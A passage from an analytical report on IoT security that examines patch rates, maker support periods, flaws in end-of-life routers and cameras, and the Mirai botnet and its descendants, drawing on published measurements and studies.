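Scans avoid this problem because many devices reveal which firmware they run. The best documented flaw is one MikroTik fixed in April 2018. 360 Netlab's *7,500+ MikroTik Routers Are Forwarding Owners’ Traffic to the Attackers* (2018) reports a scan for it four months later, on August 23 and 24. The later MikroTik figures come from a scan by the security firm Eclypsium, which Dark Reading reported in late 2021, and from Censys' *MikroTik RouterOS CVE-2023-30799*, which covers a different flaw. Rapid7 looked up how many Hikvision devices were online after the disclosure, and SecurityWeek reports a count by the security firm Cyfirma from the following year.

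| Flaw | Date of count | Exposed devices | Still vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RomPager, fixed by its supplier in 2005 | December 2014 | – | about 12 million | Check Point |
| MikroTik, fixed in April 2018 | August 2018 | 1.2 million | 370,000 (31%) | 360 Netlab |
| MikroTik, older software versions | late 2021 | – | 287,000 | Dark Reading |
| MikroTik, 2023 flaw | 2023 | over 900,000 | nearly 450,000 (almost half) | Censys |
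| Hikvision, fixed in September 2021 | after disclosure | about 3 million, all models | only some models | Rapid7 |
| Hikvision, same flaw | 2022 | 285,000 | over 80,000 (28%) | SecurityWeek |

On these figures, between a quarter and a half of exposed devices still have a flaw months after the fix comes out. Owners therefore seem to patch much more than the surveys suggest, perhaps because many MikroTik routers belong to small providers and technically minded people. MikroTik made half the core routers at one of the world's largest internet exchanges, according to *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (Ceron, Scholten and colleagues, 2020).

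Cyfirma found 80,000 Hikvision devices that were still vulnerable, more than a quarter of those it examined. Rapid7's count of 3 million can't be used as the total, because it includes models that never had the flaw and Cyfirma examined a much smaller set. Dividing 80,000 by 3 million would wrongly imply that almost every owner had patched.

In October, The Register (2018) reported an estimate by a researcher named Baines that 67.8 percent of MikroTik routers were unpatched, more than twice the share in August. This seems to contradict the table, but the October numbers almost certainly refer to a later update, because The Register also reported that only 35,000 to 40,000 devices showed a patched version, whereas 360 Netlab had found some 830,000 without the flaw.

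The available counts for the autumn 2026 flaws show only how many routers attackers might reach. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* cites a September 5 scan that found 122,500 MikroTik devices with remote login open to the internet. The scan did not test whether they were vulnerable. *Critically vulnerable MikroTik devices can be compromised with a single HTTP request* (Naprys, 2026) reports 3.5 million exposed devices for the web interface flaw. MikroTik's default firewall blocks access to that interface from the internet, so attackers could probably take over far fewer devices.

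### Why the curve flattens

The clearest measurements of a single flaw over time come from web servers. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) reports estimates that 24 to 55 percent of secure servers among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. The share was 11 percent two days after disclosure, which means at least half of the vulnerable servers had been fixed by then, and 3 percent after 60 days. An earlier flaw in the same software lasted longer, with 30 percent of the computers that were vulnerable on day four still vulnerable about six months later.

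The curve drops early because attentive owners install the patch, and automatic updates run, in the first days or weeks. The remaining devices belong mostly to people who don't know about the patch, can't install it or don't want to, so the average patching rate falls even if nobody becomes less careful.

Suppose that 70 percent of owners install a patch after two months on average, while the other 30 percent never do and replace the device after seven years on average. If both groups act at a steady rate, the share of the original devices still online and vulnerable after *t* months is

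0.7 × e^(−t/2) + 0.3 × e^(−t/84)

That gives 38 percent after four months, 26 percent after a year and 20 percent after three years. Patching accounts for nearly all of the decline in the first year. After that, owners do almost no patching, so the percentage falls only as fast as they replace their equipment.

The MikroTik counts fall even more slowly than this. They dropped 22 percent in a little over three years, from 370,000 in August 2018 to 287,000 in late 2021. If these routers last seven years on average, replacement alone should have removed more than a third. The drop was probably smaller because Eclypsium's scan also counted routers with flaws discovered after 2018, so the number with the original flaw may have fallen further.

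It is also hard to tell from such counts whether owners patched their devices or took them offline, because both remove a vulnerable router from the scan results. A router may also have changed its address. Ceron and colleagues saw about 510,000 MikroTik addresses on a typical day in summer 2019 and 4.7 million over a month. Much of the difference arose because Shodan needed about two weeks to scan the whole internet, but new addresses kept appearing after that.

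The percentage of devices that are vulnerable is a better guide to patching than the number of vulnerable devices, because it stays the same if patched and unpatched devices go offline at the same rate. But each new router sold with fixed firmware lowers the percentage without any owner installing a patch. To separate patching from new sales, researchers would have to track individual devices, for instance through an identifier that stays the same when a device's IP address changes.

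Owners also have to patch again whenever a new flaw is found. Censys found nearly 450,000 MikroTik configuration pages open to the 2023 flaw, more than the 370,000 routers that were vulnerable in 2018, and many of those devices may have had every earlier patch. CERT Polska's work suggests that AI models will make such flaws easier to find. CERT Polska published its findings early because others had already begun to reconstruct the flaws by comparing the patched software with the old version. Releasing a patch therefore helps attackers find the flaws it fixes, which leaves owners who don't install it worse off than before.

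## What happens to security when the maker stops updates

Once a maker ends support, even diligent owners have no new updates to install. Researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in the old firmware, so the number of known flaws usually grows each year. How much of its life a device spends without updates depends on how long the maker promised to provide them and how long the owner keeps the device.

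### How long makers promise updates

Since April 29, 2024, British law has required makers of most connected products to publish a minimum support period. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* compared the periods they promised soon afterward.

| Device | Maker | Minimum promise in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Ezviz | Until 2031 |
| Cameras | Ring | Until 2028 |
| Cameras | Arlo, Ubiquiti | None published |
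| Cameras and smart plugs | TP-Link | Three years after end of sale |
| Smart speakers | Amazon | Four years after end of sale |
| Thermostats | Tado | Ten years, to at least 2034 |
| Thermostats | Google | Five years from launch |
| Baby monitors | Hubble | Two years |
| Tumble dryers | Bosch, Miele | Ten years |
| Tumble dryers | Beko | One year |

Bosch and Beko make the same kind of machine, so technical limits can hardly explain a tenfold difference. The starting date matters as much as the number of years. When guaranteed support starts at launch, people who buy later get less of it. Someone who buys a Google thermostat three years after launch gets two years of guaranteed updates. Google's smoke alarm was still on sale in 2024, although its guaranteed support had ended in June 2020. Google told Which? that the alarm was still getting critical security updates, but buyers could not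 know how long those would continue.

BGR's *5 Wi-Fi Router Brands With The Longest Software Support* cites Consumer Reports' finding that Netgear, Google, Linksys and Amazon recommend a new router every three to five years, because firmware support tends to end around then. If routers sold at a steady rate, and each got four years of updates from the day it was bought and stayed in use for exactly seven years, 43 percent of those in use would be unsupported at any time. If seven years were instead the average, and owners retired routers at random regardless of age, the share would be 56 percent.

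BGR also says that only about one in five consumers waits more than four years to replace a router, which would make the unsupported share much smaller. That figure is hard to reconcile with the American speed tests, in which about a third of samples still came from Wi-Fi generations already on sale before 2019.

Internet providers often give no period at all, and Which? thinks that customers should stop using several of BT's routers.

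### What buyers are told

In September and October 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, acted as shoppers and looked up 184 connected products in 64 categories, including routers, cameras and smart plugs. They spent up to three minutes on each maker's product page looking for a support period or end date. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that they found neither on 163 of the pages, or 88.6 percent.

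The staff then allowed three minutes for a Google search and found an answer for 60 products. Of these, 43 had nothing on their product page, and for 30 of the 43 the information was elsewhere on the maker's own website. After both searches, 120 of the 184 products, or 65 percent, still had no answer. The 88.6 percent figure therefore reflects only what a shopper sees on the product page, and some of those makers did have a policy.

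The support information that the staff did find was sometimes misleading. Two product pages advertised "lifetime" support, but the maker's support page gave an end date in 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. The staff also read in Google's AI summary that another device would get updates for three to six months, but that figure was its battery life.

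The FTC staff drew their sample largely from lists of recommended products, so unknown brands on online marketplaces probably do worse. Which? looked at such brands in *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*. In the first two days of the British law, it searched Amazon, eBay and Temu for wireless cameras and smart doorbells and judged that 248 of 282 listings broke the rule on update policies.

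Well-known brands did better. Which? found that 76 of 128 had a policy that met the rule, 23 had an unclear one, and 29 neither published a policy nor replied. In the American study, the figure was about one product page in nine, but Which? accepted a policy anywhere on a brand's website and also asked the makers directly, so the law accounts for only part of the gap. TP-Link's change in policy is clearer evidence that the law had some effect. *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates* reports that before the law, TP-Link consistently gave no support period for its devices. Afterward, the company promised three years from the end of sale.

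Nobody seems to have repeated the FTC's count. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether makers give researchers a way to report flaws. IoT Insider reports that 199 of the 491 companies examined did, or 41 percent. A maker without such a channel may not learn about a flaw during the support period, let alone after it.

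*Regulating Smart Device Support Periods* (Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 993 people in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the Netherlands. A majority expected updates to last as long as the device, and respondents expected nearly every type of device in the survey to last more than five years. Few saw the end of updates as a strong reason to stop using a device, and a better product or declining performance mattered much more.

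Some owners never learn that support has ended. The British broadband site thinkbroadband describes a TP-Link router whose update button incorrectly showed that it had the latest firmware. TP-Link had already stopped supporting the model, but an owner who checked for updates would have been reassured.

### Flaws found after support ends

Most flaws discovered after a model's retirement were already in its firmware when updates stopped. Wang and colleagues, whose scans found over two million end-of-life devices online, also collected every published flaw they could find in 433 retired D-Link models. They found 294 flaws, which affected 125 of the models. Of those flaws, 182 (62 percent) were discovered after the end-of-life date.

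Between 2013 and 2019, researchers reported 16 flaws in D-Link's DIR-600 router, which the company had already retired. In 2020, they reported five in the DSL-2640B, another retired model, and D-Link said it would not fix them.

The 62 percent depends on when Wang and colleagues looked. Researchers had already had ten years to find flaws in a model after its retirement if it was retired a decade earlier, but almost no time if it was retired in 2020. The share for the newer models on their list has probably risen since. Researchers may also prefer old equipment because it is cheap and easier to break into.

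An owner who looked up a model in the official catalogue of vulnerabilities would have missed many of these flaws. Sixty-eight of the 294 had no official identifier, and Wang and colleagues found them through published attack programs. The catalogue's entries also omitted some affected models. The researchers' own DIR-818LW had six known flaws in one firmware version, but none of the six official entries listed that model.

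Of the 1,272,156 D-Link devices in the researchers' last scan, 1,172,443 (92 percent) belonged to a model with at least one known flaw. That count includes flaws of moderate severity, and the researchers inferred each device's flaws from its model without testing it. Counting only high-risk flaws lowers the number to 518,936, or 41 percent. This figure better estimates how many devices a botnet operator could use, although both figures rely on search results that were often out of date.

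Wang and colleagues also measured the connections of 8,636 such devices with flaws that would give an attacker full control, and estimated that together they could produce at least 2.79 terabits of traffic per second. Over four fifths of that came from two models, the DIR-600 and the DCS-930L camera, averaging around 330 megabits per second for each device. Both have network ports that can carry only 100 megabits per second, so the true total is probably less than half the estimate, though that would still be a lot of traffic for so few old devices.

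### Testing old firmware against public attacks

Published lists include only the flaws reported for a given model. To find out how many others exist, Tay and colleagues tried already public attack programs on firmware from many models.

Researchers collected 9,156 firmware files from eight brands of routers and cameras. They tried to run each file on an ordinary computer that imitated the device, a technique called rehosting, so that they didn't have to buy hundreds of old routers. This worked for 3,569 files, from 566 models. They then tested each of these files with 54 exploits for flaws published between 2010 and 2025. They took 26 of the exploits from an existing toolkit and wrote the other 28 from public descriptions, choosing only flaws that an average programmer could turn into a working attack in less than a day.

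The first run produced 990 combinations of a model and an exploit that seemed to work. Many were only crashes, which the imperfect imitation can cause by itself, so the team compared each crash with one from a model known to have the flaw and threw out those that looked different. That left 467 combinations across 312 models.

In 422 of the 467 combinations, neither the maker nor anyone else had publicly reported that the model was vulnerable. Owners of the 290 models involved had no way of knowing that their devices were at risk, but an attacker could have tried the published exploit on them. In 260 of these 422 combinations, the exploit still worked on the newest firmware, so updating would not have helped.

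Tay and colleagues checked 60 of the 422 by hand and confirmed 47. Their paper gives the error rate as 18.3 percent, but 13 errors out of 60 is 21.7 percent. If the sample is typical, about 330 of the 422 are real. Nine of the 13 errors were crashes caused by a different flaw that nobody had reported for that device, so those devices were not necessarily safer.

The results are weak evidence of which brand is most secure. None of the 34 TP-Link models was vulnerable, but only two of the exploits were for TP-Link equipment. With only five exploits, the team found 110 of 161 Asus models vulnerable. A different selection of attacks would have produced a different ranking. More than 7,000 router and firmware flaws are on public record and the team tried 54, so testing more would almost certainly have found more vulnerable models.

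### How solid is the figure of one million devices?

Tay and colleagues estimate that 1.04 million devices are still vulnerable even with their newest firmware. This figure is an average of four weeks of ZoomEye results from April and May 2025, with a range of 0.84 to 1.24 million.

Their count of more than 150,000 active D-Link DIR-632 routers gives reason for doubt. When Wang and colleagues searched ZoomEye for the same model several years earlier, it listed 2,317, and only 35 percent of the ones they checked were really that router. D-Link had already retired the model by then, so the number of real routers is very unlikely to have grown sixtyfold. A change in how ZoomEye recognises devices seems a better explanation, though the earlier search could have missed most of them.

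If 43 percent of the results were correct, as in the earlier check of ten models, the 1.04 million would fall to about 450,000. Tay and colleagues think the real number is much higher than their estimate because scans miss most home devices. But a device that nobody can reach from the internet is much harder to recruit into a botnet.

About 1.88 million of the vulnerable devices were past end of life and 60,800 still had support, counting both patched and unpatched models. In 328 of the 467 combinations of exploit and model, the exploit came out after the model's support had ended. The choice of exploits partly explains this, since nearly half dated from 2019 or earlier and newer models may no longer contain the same code.

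The makers of 109 models never disclosed or patched the flaw, even though they still supported those models when the exploit became public. These models accounted for 0.85 million of the devices. A law that lengthened support periods would have helped their owners only if it also required makers to check which of their products had the flaw.

Neglecting retired models can also endanger newer ones, because makers reuse code. Thirteen of the exploits worked on both retired and supported models, and the public reports for four of those had named only the retired model. The Asus RT-AC58U, for example, got updates until December 2024 but had a flaw that researchers had reported in an older Asus router. Sixty percent of the functions in the two routers' web server software were almost identical.

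### Fifteen Netgear models and one patch

Netgear's handling of a 2017 flaw, traced by Tay and colleagues, shows how a disclosure process can miss vulnerable models. A researcher reported the flaw in four models of the DGN2200 family. Netgear accepted that one of them was vulnerable, rejected the other three, and found six more in its own tests. Years later, Tay and colleagues ran the exploit on their firmware collection and found another five.

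| Number of models | What Netgear did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Acknowledged the flaw and released a patch |
| 6 | Acknowledged the flaw but released no patch, because the models were end-of-life |
| 2 | Said that they were not vulnerable |
| 1 | Said that the model did not exist |
| 5 | Never mentioned them |

Tay and colleagues could not test the two models that Netgear declared safe, so Netgear may have been right about them. Excluding all three rejected models leaves one patch among 12 models instead of 15.

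Owners of the six end-of-life models who read the notice were arguably better off, because they at least learned that they should replace their router. Owners of the five forgotten models could have checked Netgear's list, not found their router and concluded that it was safe. An attacker could also have used the list to work out which related models to try.

### What attackers use

None of this proves that criminals exploit the flaws in old devices. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that it has evidence attackers have used. In 2025 it added 181 flaws in network edge devices, which are routers, firewalls and other equipment between a network and the internet. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) sorts these flaws by whether the affected product was still supported.

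| Status | VulnCheck's definition | Share of the 181 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| End of life | The maker says so, or has released no update for five years or more | 33.7% |
| Likely end of life | No update for two years or more | 8.8% |
| End of sale | The maker has stopped selling the product | 4.4% |
| Supported | The maker says so, or has released an update within two years | 53% |

The first two rows add up to VulnCheck's headline figure of 42.5 percent. VulnCheck's definition is somewhat broader than the one used here, because a maker that has released nothing for two years might still fix a serious flaw if it learned of one. But a product counts as supported if its maker says it is, whatever the maker does in practice.

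Botnets were known to use 35 of the flaws. VulnCheck's chart shows that 21 of these (60 percent) affected products at or probably at end of life, although VulnCheck writes 65 percent in its text. The share among the other 146 flaws works out at about 38 percent, so botnets seem to rely more on unsupported equipment than other attackers do. Much of the difference may come from the kind of device, since botnets mostly used flaws in cheap consumer routers, while all seven flaws linked to ransomware were in business products.

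These percentages count flaws and don't directly measure how many devices attackers hijacked. A flaw in a router model with 500 units online counts as much as one in a model with 500,000, so an attacker could hijack more devices through one flaw in a popular supported model than through twenty flaws in little-used, unsupported ones. The 42.5 percent figure also doesn't show that attackers prefer old devices. If about half the routers in use are unsupported, as the rough calculation above suggests, attackers with no preference would produce a similar figure.

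The figures show that attackers find unsupported devices worth the effort and that flaws remain useful to them for a very long time. Someone published a working exploit for the D-Link DSL-2750U in July 2015, but the flaw got an official identifier only in mid-2025, after VulnCheck and its partners had noticed attacks.

The American government's list of exploited flaws, maintained by CISA, included 43 of the 181 flaws, so a company that follows only that list would miss most of them. CISA normally lists a flaw only if a fix exists, which excludes many flaws in retired products, and it gives priority to equipment that federal agencies are likely to own.

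### Abandoned apps

A camera or smart plug can also become less safe because of the phone app that controls it. Kang and colleagues examined 61,500 Android apps for connected devices that had either left Google's app store or gone two years without an update. They found security risks in 73.6 percent of them, mainly third-party software components with published flaws.

An app can also keep sending data to an internet address that its maker no longer pays for. Anyone who registers the lapsed address could receive that data, such as when the lights go on or whether a door is locked. Thirty of the 1,000 most-installed apps were sending data to addresses that no longer worked properly.

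These results are weaker evidence than they look, because 33 of the 100 apps that the researchers checked by hand had nothing to do with a connected device, and a component with a published flaw is not always exploitable in a particular app. The main danger is to the owner's privacy. Reading a smart plug's schedule doesn't give an attacker a device to relay traffic through, so abandoned apps probably add few machines to botnets.

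### Late patches

Makers sometimes patch a retired model when a flaw is serious enough. Wang and colleagues found that D-Link had released new firmware for 27 models after their end-of-life dates. They examined six of the flaws that these releases fixed, then searched for them in the rest of D-Link's retired range. They found 97 vulnerable models, counting a model once for each flaw it had.

D-Link had repaired 28 of the 97. Another 17 had a patch that did not work, and 52 had no patch. All 17 failed patches were for the same flaw, which affected 21 models. D-Link had patched all 21, but most received an incomplete fix. These six flaws were favourable cases, because the researchers chose flaws for which D-Link had released at least one late patch. Most flaws in retired models had none.

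Other mistakes had more to do with keeping track of files than with programming. Wang and colleagues could not install the two latest updates on the DIR-818LW they had bought. One was identical to the file for a different hardware version, so D-Link had probably uploaded the wrong file. In another model, an access point, the 2015 update brought back a flaw that a 2013 update had fixed.

Publicity seems to encourage repairs. D-Link repaired 11 of the 16 vulnerable models listed in the official catalogue, compared with 17 of the 81 that weren't listed. The listings may have prompted the repairs, or D-Link may have told the catalogue's maintainers about models it was already fixing.

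A late patch can also reveal flaws in similar models that don't get one. Wang and colleagues compared the firmware before and after these patches and identified 13 vulnerable models that no public source had listed.

### Replacement firmware and open code

Unlike a single late patch, replacement firmware from volunteers may continue to receive fixes for new flaws for years. It suits a technically minded owner with a popular router. Few other owners will install it, though, and a failed installation can leave the router unusable.

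Many of the oldest routers can't run replacement firmware written by volunteers. Since 2021 OpenWrt, the best-known project, has required at least 8 megabytes of storage and 64 megabytes of memory, more than many cheap models from around 2010 have. Volunteers also need working software for the Wi-Fi chip, which its maker may not publish, and few of them write firmware for cameras.

Makers could publish their source code when support ends, which would let volunteers repair the original firmware instead of writing their own. But makers often don't own all the code. A company that had licensed RomPager, for instance, could not simply have published it. Published code also makes flaws easier for attackers to find, and it protects nobody until someone writes a fix and owners install it. The maker could spare owners that step by using its final automatic update to direct devices to a server that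 the volunteers run. Whoever controlled that server would then control every device that trusted it, which is a large responsibility for unpaid volunteers.

Keeping the last official firmware available would be cheaper. For a hacking contest in 2025, a team from the security company Trail of Bits broke into a Netgear router and a Bitdefender Box, a home network security device discontinued in 2021. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* reports that the Box's update servers were offline, so the team had to recover what seemed to be the latest firmware from old copies of the Box's phone app. An ordinary owner who had missed the last update would have had little chance of getting it. The attacks required access to the home network, so they would not by themselves have let someone take over these devices from across the internet.

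Some makers switch the product off instead. Hive announced that its View cameras would stop working on August 1, 2025. This wastes a working camera and angers its owner, but it also gives the owner a reason to unplug it. A maker can't easily do this to a router, because it would cut off the owner's internet connection.

Tay and colleagues would prefer makers to phase out support gradually, continuing security fixes for some time after other updates stop. In their data, newly exploitable combinations kept appearing at a steady pace for three or four years after end of life, then slowed. Part of that slowdown is probably an artefact, because the data ended in September 2025, before a model retired in 2023 could reach its fourth year after end of life. Three extra years of fixes would bring a router with four years of support up to the average service life of seven, but routers that stay in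 use for ten years or more would still outlast their fixes.

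## Mirai and the persistence of default passwords

A device whose firmware has no mistakes can still be open to attack if it keeps its factory password. In 2016, many cameras, video recorders and routers accepted logins from anywhere on the internet and had the same password on every unit. The Mirai malware turned such devices into a botnet. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai's creators ran a company that sold Minecraft game servers protection against attacks, and they used Mirai to launch the attacks.

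Each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find devices that offered Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine remotely with typed commands. When it found one, it tried ten logins from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If a login worked, the attackers' server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching as well. Most owners probably noticed nothing. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) describes measurements in which infected devices used hardly any extra power and responded only milliseconds more slowly, although some crashed while taking part in an attack.

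### How researchers counted the infections

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the outbreak with a network telescope, a system that recorded all traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. They could recognise Mirai by a number that accompanies every request to open a connection. This number is normally random, but Mirai set it to the address it was contacting. The chance of a random number matching that address is about one in four billion.

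Between July 2016 and February 2017, the telescope received 116.2 billion of these requests from 55.4 million addresses. Home connections change address, so that address count is far higher than the number of devices in the botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted the addresses scanning at the start of each hour.

| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2016, after ten minutes | 11,000 |
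| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | about 100,000 |

In September, Mirai knocked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline with one of the largest attacks then on record. Unlike the earlier growth, the November peak came from a variant of Mirai that exploited a flaw in home routers' remote management service, the kind providers use to install updates. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterward, and the extra infections faded.

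Antonakakis and colleagues tried to identify the infected devices by looking up their addresses in internet scans made within twenty minutes of Mirai's own scanning activity. They could identify the device in under a third of the records. Cameras and video recorders made up 37 percent of the records from one type of service and routers 50 percent of those from another, so it isn't clear which were more common overall. They name Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik as the makers with the most infected devices. D-Link, whose retired models dominate the scans of end-of-life equipment, accounted for 38 percent of the records from file-transfer services.

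### What a restart removes

Mirai ran in a device's memory, so a restart removed it. The weakness it used remained, because the device came back with the same password and open login. The source code also remained available after one of Mirai's creators published it on September 30, 2016, and anyone could build a new botnet from it.

Owners often could not have fixed the weakness even if they had known about it. According to *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017), the infected devices had no way to update their firmware, and some might not have let the owner change the password.

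A device that was cleaned but otherwise unchanged was soon targeted again. The telescope's figures work out to an average of one Mirai request per address about every twelve minutes over the seven months. Each attempt tried only some of the passwords, so a vulnerable device might stay uninfected through a few attempts, but probably not for a whole day.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, three times each. Restarting removed the malware from all seven. The router was reinfected after an average of 1 minute 50 seconds, a satellite receiver after five and a half minutes and a printer after 19 minutes. Three network storage units took between 15 and 47 minutes.

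The seventh device, a camera, still had its factory password, but a simple limit on login attempts kept it uninfected throughout the 48-hour test. The camera blocked all logins for half an hour after a wrong password, and the botnet guessed wrong so often that it kept triggering the block.

Infections in real homes were much less likely to return. Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers of a European internet provider that had quarantined their connections because of Mirai. Only five showed signs of infection again during the next five months. About 40 percent of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, which would explain part of the difference. However, the provider also left a control group of 43 infected customers uninformed for two weeks. By then, 74 percent were clean, and they stayed clean for at least three more weeks. Quarantine raised the share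 to 92 percent, while an email made no measurable difference.

Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the low reinfection rate. More than a third of the infections in the control group disappeared within an hour, so some devices may have been exposed only briefly, for instance while connected to a different network. The lab result still holds for a vulnerable device that stays exposed, but many devices seem to stop being exposed without their owners intending it.

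Restarting also works less well against newer malware. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) explains that the Mozi botnet copies itself into the folders from which a device starts its programs. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes much the same behavior in FlyLegit, which has been spreading since late 2025 through weak Telnet passwords and known flaws, including one from 2018. C0XMO, a 2026 variant of Gafgyt, the malware family that preceded Mirai, does much the same. ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026) reports that C0XMO gets in through a flaw in DD-WRT, a replacement firmware for routers.

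Mirai's published source code has probably remained in use longer than most of the devices it first infected. By early 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests several competing operators. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) reports more than 116 variants. The state-backed botnet Raptor Train also used malware based on Mirai.

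### The original device types ten years later

Routers and cameras are still the main targets in the security company Zscaler's latest data, according to *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026). The data also included attacks on a 13-year-old Linksys flaw. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (JPCERT/CC, 2026) found that many of the Japanese addresses searching for Telnet in late 2025 appeared to belong to video recorders.

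Some makers responded to Mirai by giving each device a random password or switching off Telnet, according to *HoneyIoT* (2023), which concludes that simple password guessing over Telnet no longer works. FlyLegit shows that this conclusion is too strong, and attackers can also guess passwords on other services. In June and July 2026, an attacker hijacked 14,530 Dahua cameras, mainly in Ukraine and Russia. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) reports that the attacker got into 12,324 of them (85 percent) by guessing passwords on Dahua's own remote access service. One of the first passwords on the attacker's list was also on Mirai's 2016 list, as the factory setting for Dahua recorders.

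An old password doesn't prove that these are the same cameras as ten years ago, because a maker can keep using it in new models and an owner can set it by hand.

Counts of exposed logins have a similar limitation. Rapid7 (2020) found 278,472 Cisco and 108,065 Huawei devices with Telnet open to the internet, and cited estimates that 14 and 11 percent of them, respectively, accepted a factory login, which would be about 51,000 devices. In January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, counted about 800,000 open Telnet services of all kinds, according to TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks*. If the 2020 percentages applied to all of them, roughly 100,000 would still accept a factory password. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the mix of makers is different and some owners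 will have changed their passwords since 2020.

In July 2026, Censys found 117,000 login pages for one common type of fibre router open to the internet, and took this as a sign that many owners had kept the factory settings. An open login page suggests that nobody has restricted access to it, but it doesn't show whether the router still uses its default password.

### The largest descendants

The biggest recent botnets in the Mirai line rely less on factory passwords than Mirai did.

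Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and infects routers and video recorders. Censys says Aisuru's operators constantly look for new firmware flaws. According to court documents cited in TechNadu's *4 Major Botnets Dismantled*, Kimwolf, a variant for Android TV boxes and tablets, was derived from Aisuru in October 2025. Cloudflare estimates that the two together include 1 to 4 million infected devices, according to VPNCentral's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals*. For Kimwolf alone, FastNetMon's *Kimwolf* (2025) reports 1.83 million active devices in one day and 3.6 million addresses in total.

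Dysphoria, which emerged in 2026, is smaller. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* reports more than 200,000 devices and links the botnet to the earlier JackSkid and Fbot botnets. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026) lists about 296,000 devices. The Azerbaijani notice *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected* says the botnet both guesses passwords and exploits known flaws.

Estimates of the Eleven11bot botnet's size in 2025 differ by a factor of more than 17. TechRadar's *Another huge new botnet is infecting thousands of webcams and video recorders* gives 86,000 devices, but TechSpot reports one estimate of under 5,000 and another of 20,000 to 30,000. One researcher thinks the highest count came from mistaking ordinary device information for signs of infection.

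Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026) describes Evooo1Bot, a botnet that uses hijacked devices as relays. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) lists ten flaws that the botnet exploits, with official identifiers dated from 2007 to 2025.

| Botnet | Estimated size | Main devices | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf | 1.8 million in one day | Android TV boxes, tablets | Open debugging service |
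| Aisuru | 1 to 4 million, with Kimwolf | Routers, video recorders | Newly found flaws |
| Dysphoria | 200,000 to 296,000 | Routers, cameras, gateways | Guessed passwords, known flaws |
| Eleven11bot | Under 5,000 to 86,000 | Cameras, video recorders | A newly found flaw, possibly weak passwords |
| Evooo1Bot | – | Routers and other edge devices | Guessed passwords, known flaws |

Some of the flaws that Aisuru and Eleven11bot used were new, so they may have been zero-days at first. Kimwolf's method is more like Mirai's, because it relies on a bad choice of settings rather than a programming mistake. The debugging service it uses is meant for developers but was left open. Many of the TV boxes sit behind a home router that should have protected them, but Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy networks, whose relays were already inside the home.

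### Does the population ever shrink?

The number of Mirai infections fell by about two thirds between September 2016 and February 2017, which suggests that the supply of vulnerable devices can shrink. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections in Telefónica Colombia's network dropped by 38,589, or 98.5 percent. Customers don't replace equipment that fast, so the provider had probably blocked the logins or changed its routers' settings. Other malware may also have taken over some of the devices, which would have hidden them from this count.

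Something similar may have happened in January 2026. hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) report in *2026-01-14* that the Telnet traffic reaching the security company GreyNoise's sensors fell by 59 percent on a single day and stayed low. Eighteen networks stopped sending it entirely. A drop that sudden looks much more like filtering by network operators than like owners unplugging their cameras.

Ordinary replacement must also have removed most of the original devices. If 300,000 devices were vulnerable to Mirai's password guessing in September 2016, and owners retired them at random after seven years on average, about 70,000 would still be in use today, even if nobody had changed a password. An average of five years would leave 39,000, and ten years 108,000. Any of these totals would be enough for several useful botnets, but far too few to account for the millions of devices in recent ones.

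The rest must come mostly from devices that Mirai never infected, including many sold since. The clearest example is Kimwolf's TV boxes, which ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) describes as uncertified products. In August, The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) reported on routers that were insecure for a different reason, because they shipped with implants, though only 203 of the hosts found online exposed one of the two implants.

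Old software can also enter new products through the chip makers' development kits, as RomPager did. Censys found more than 500,000 machines, including over 82,000 Wi-Fi cameras, running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. The total has been falling gradually, so new sales don't seem to be replacing all the machines that disappear.

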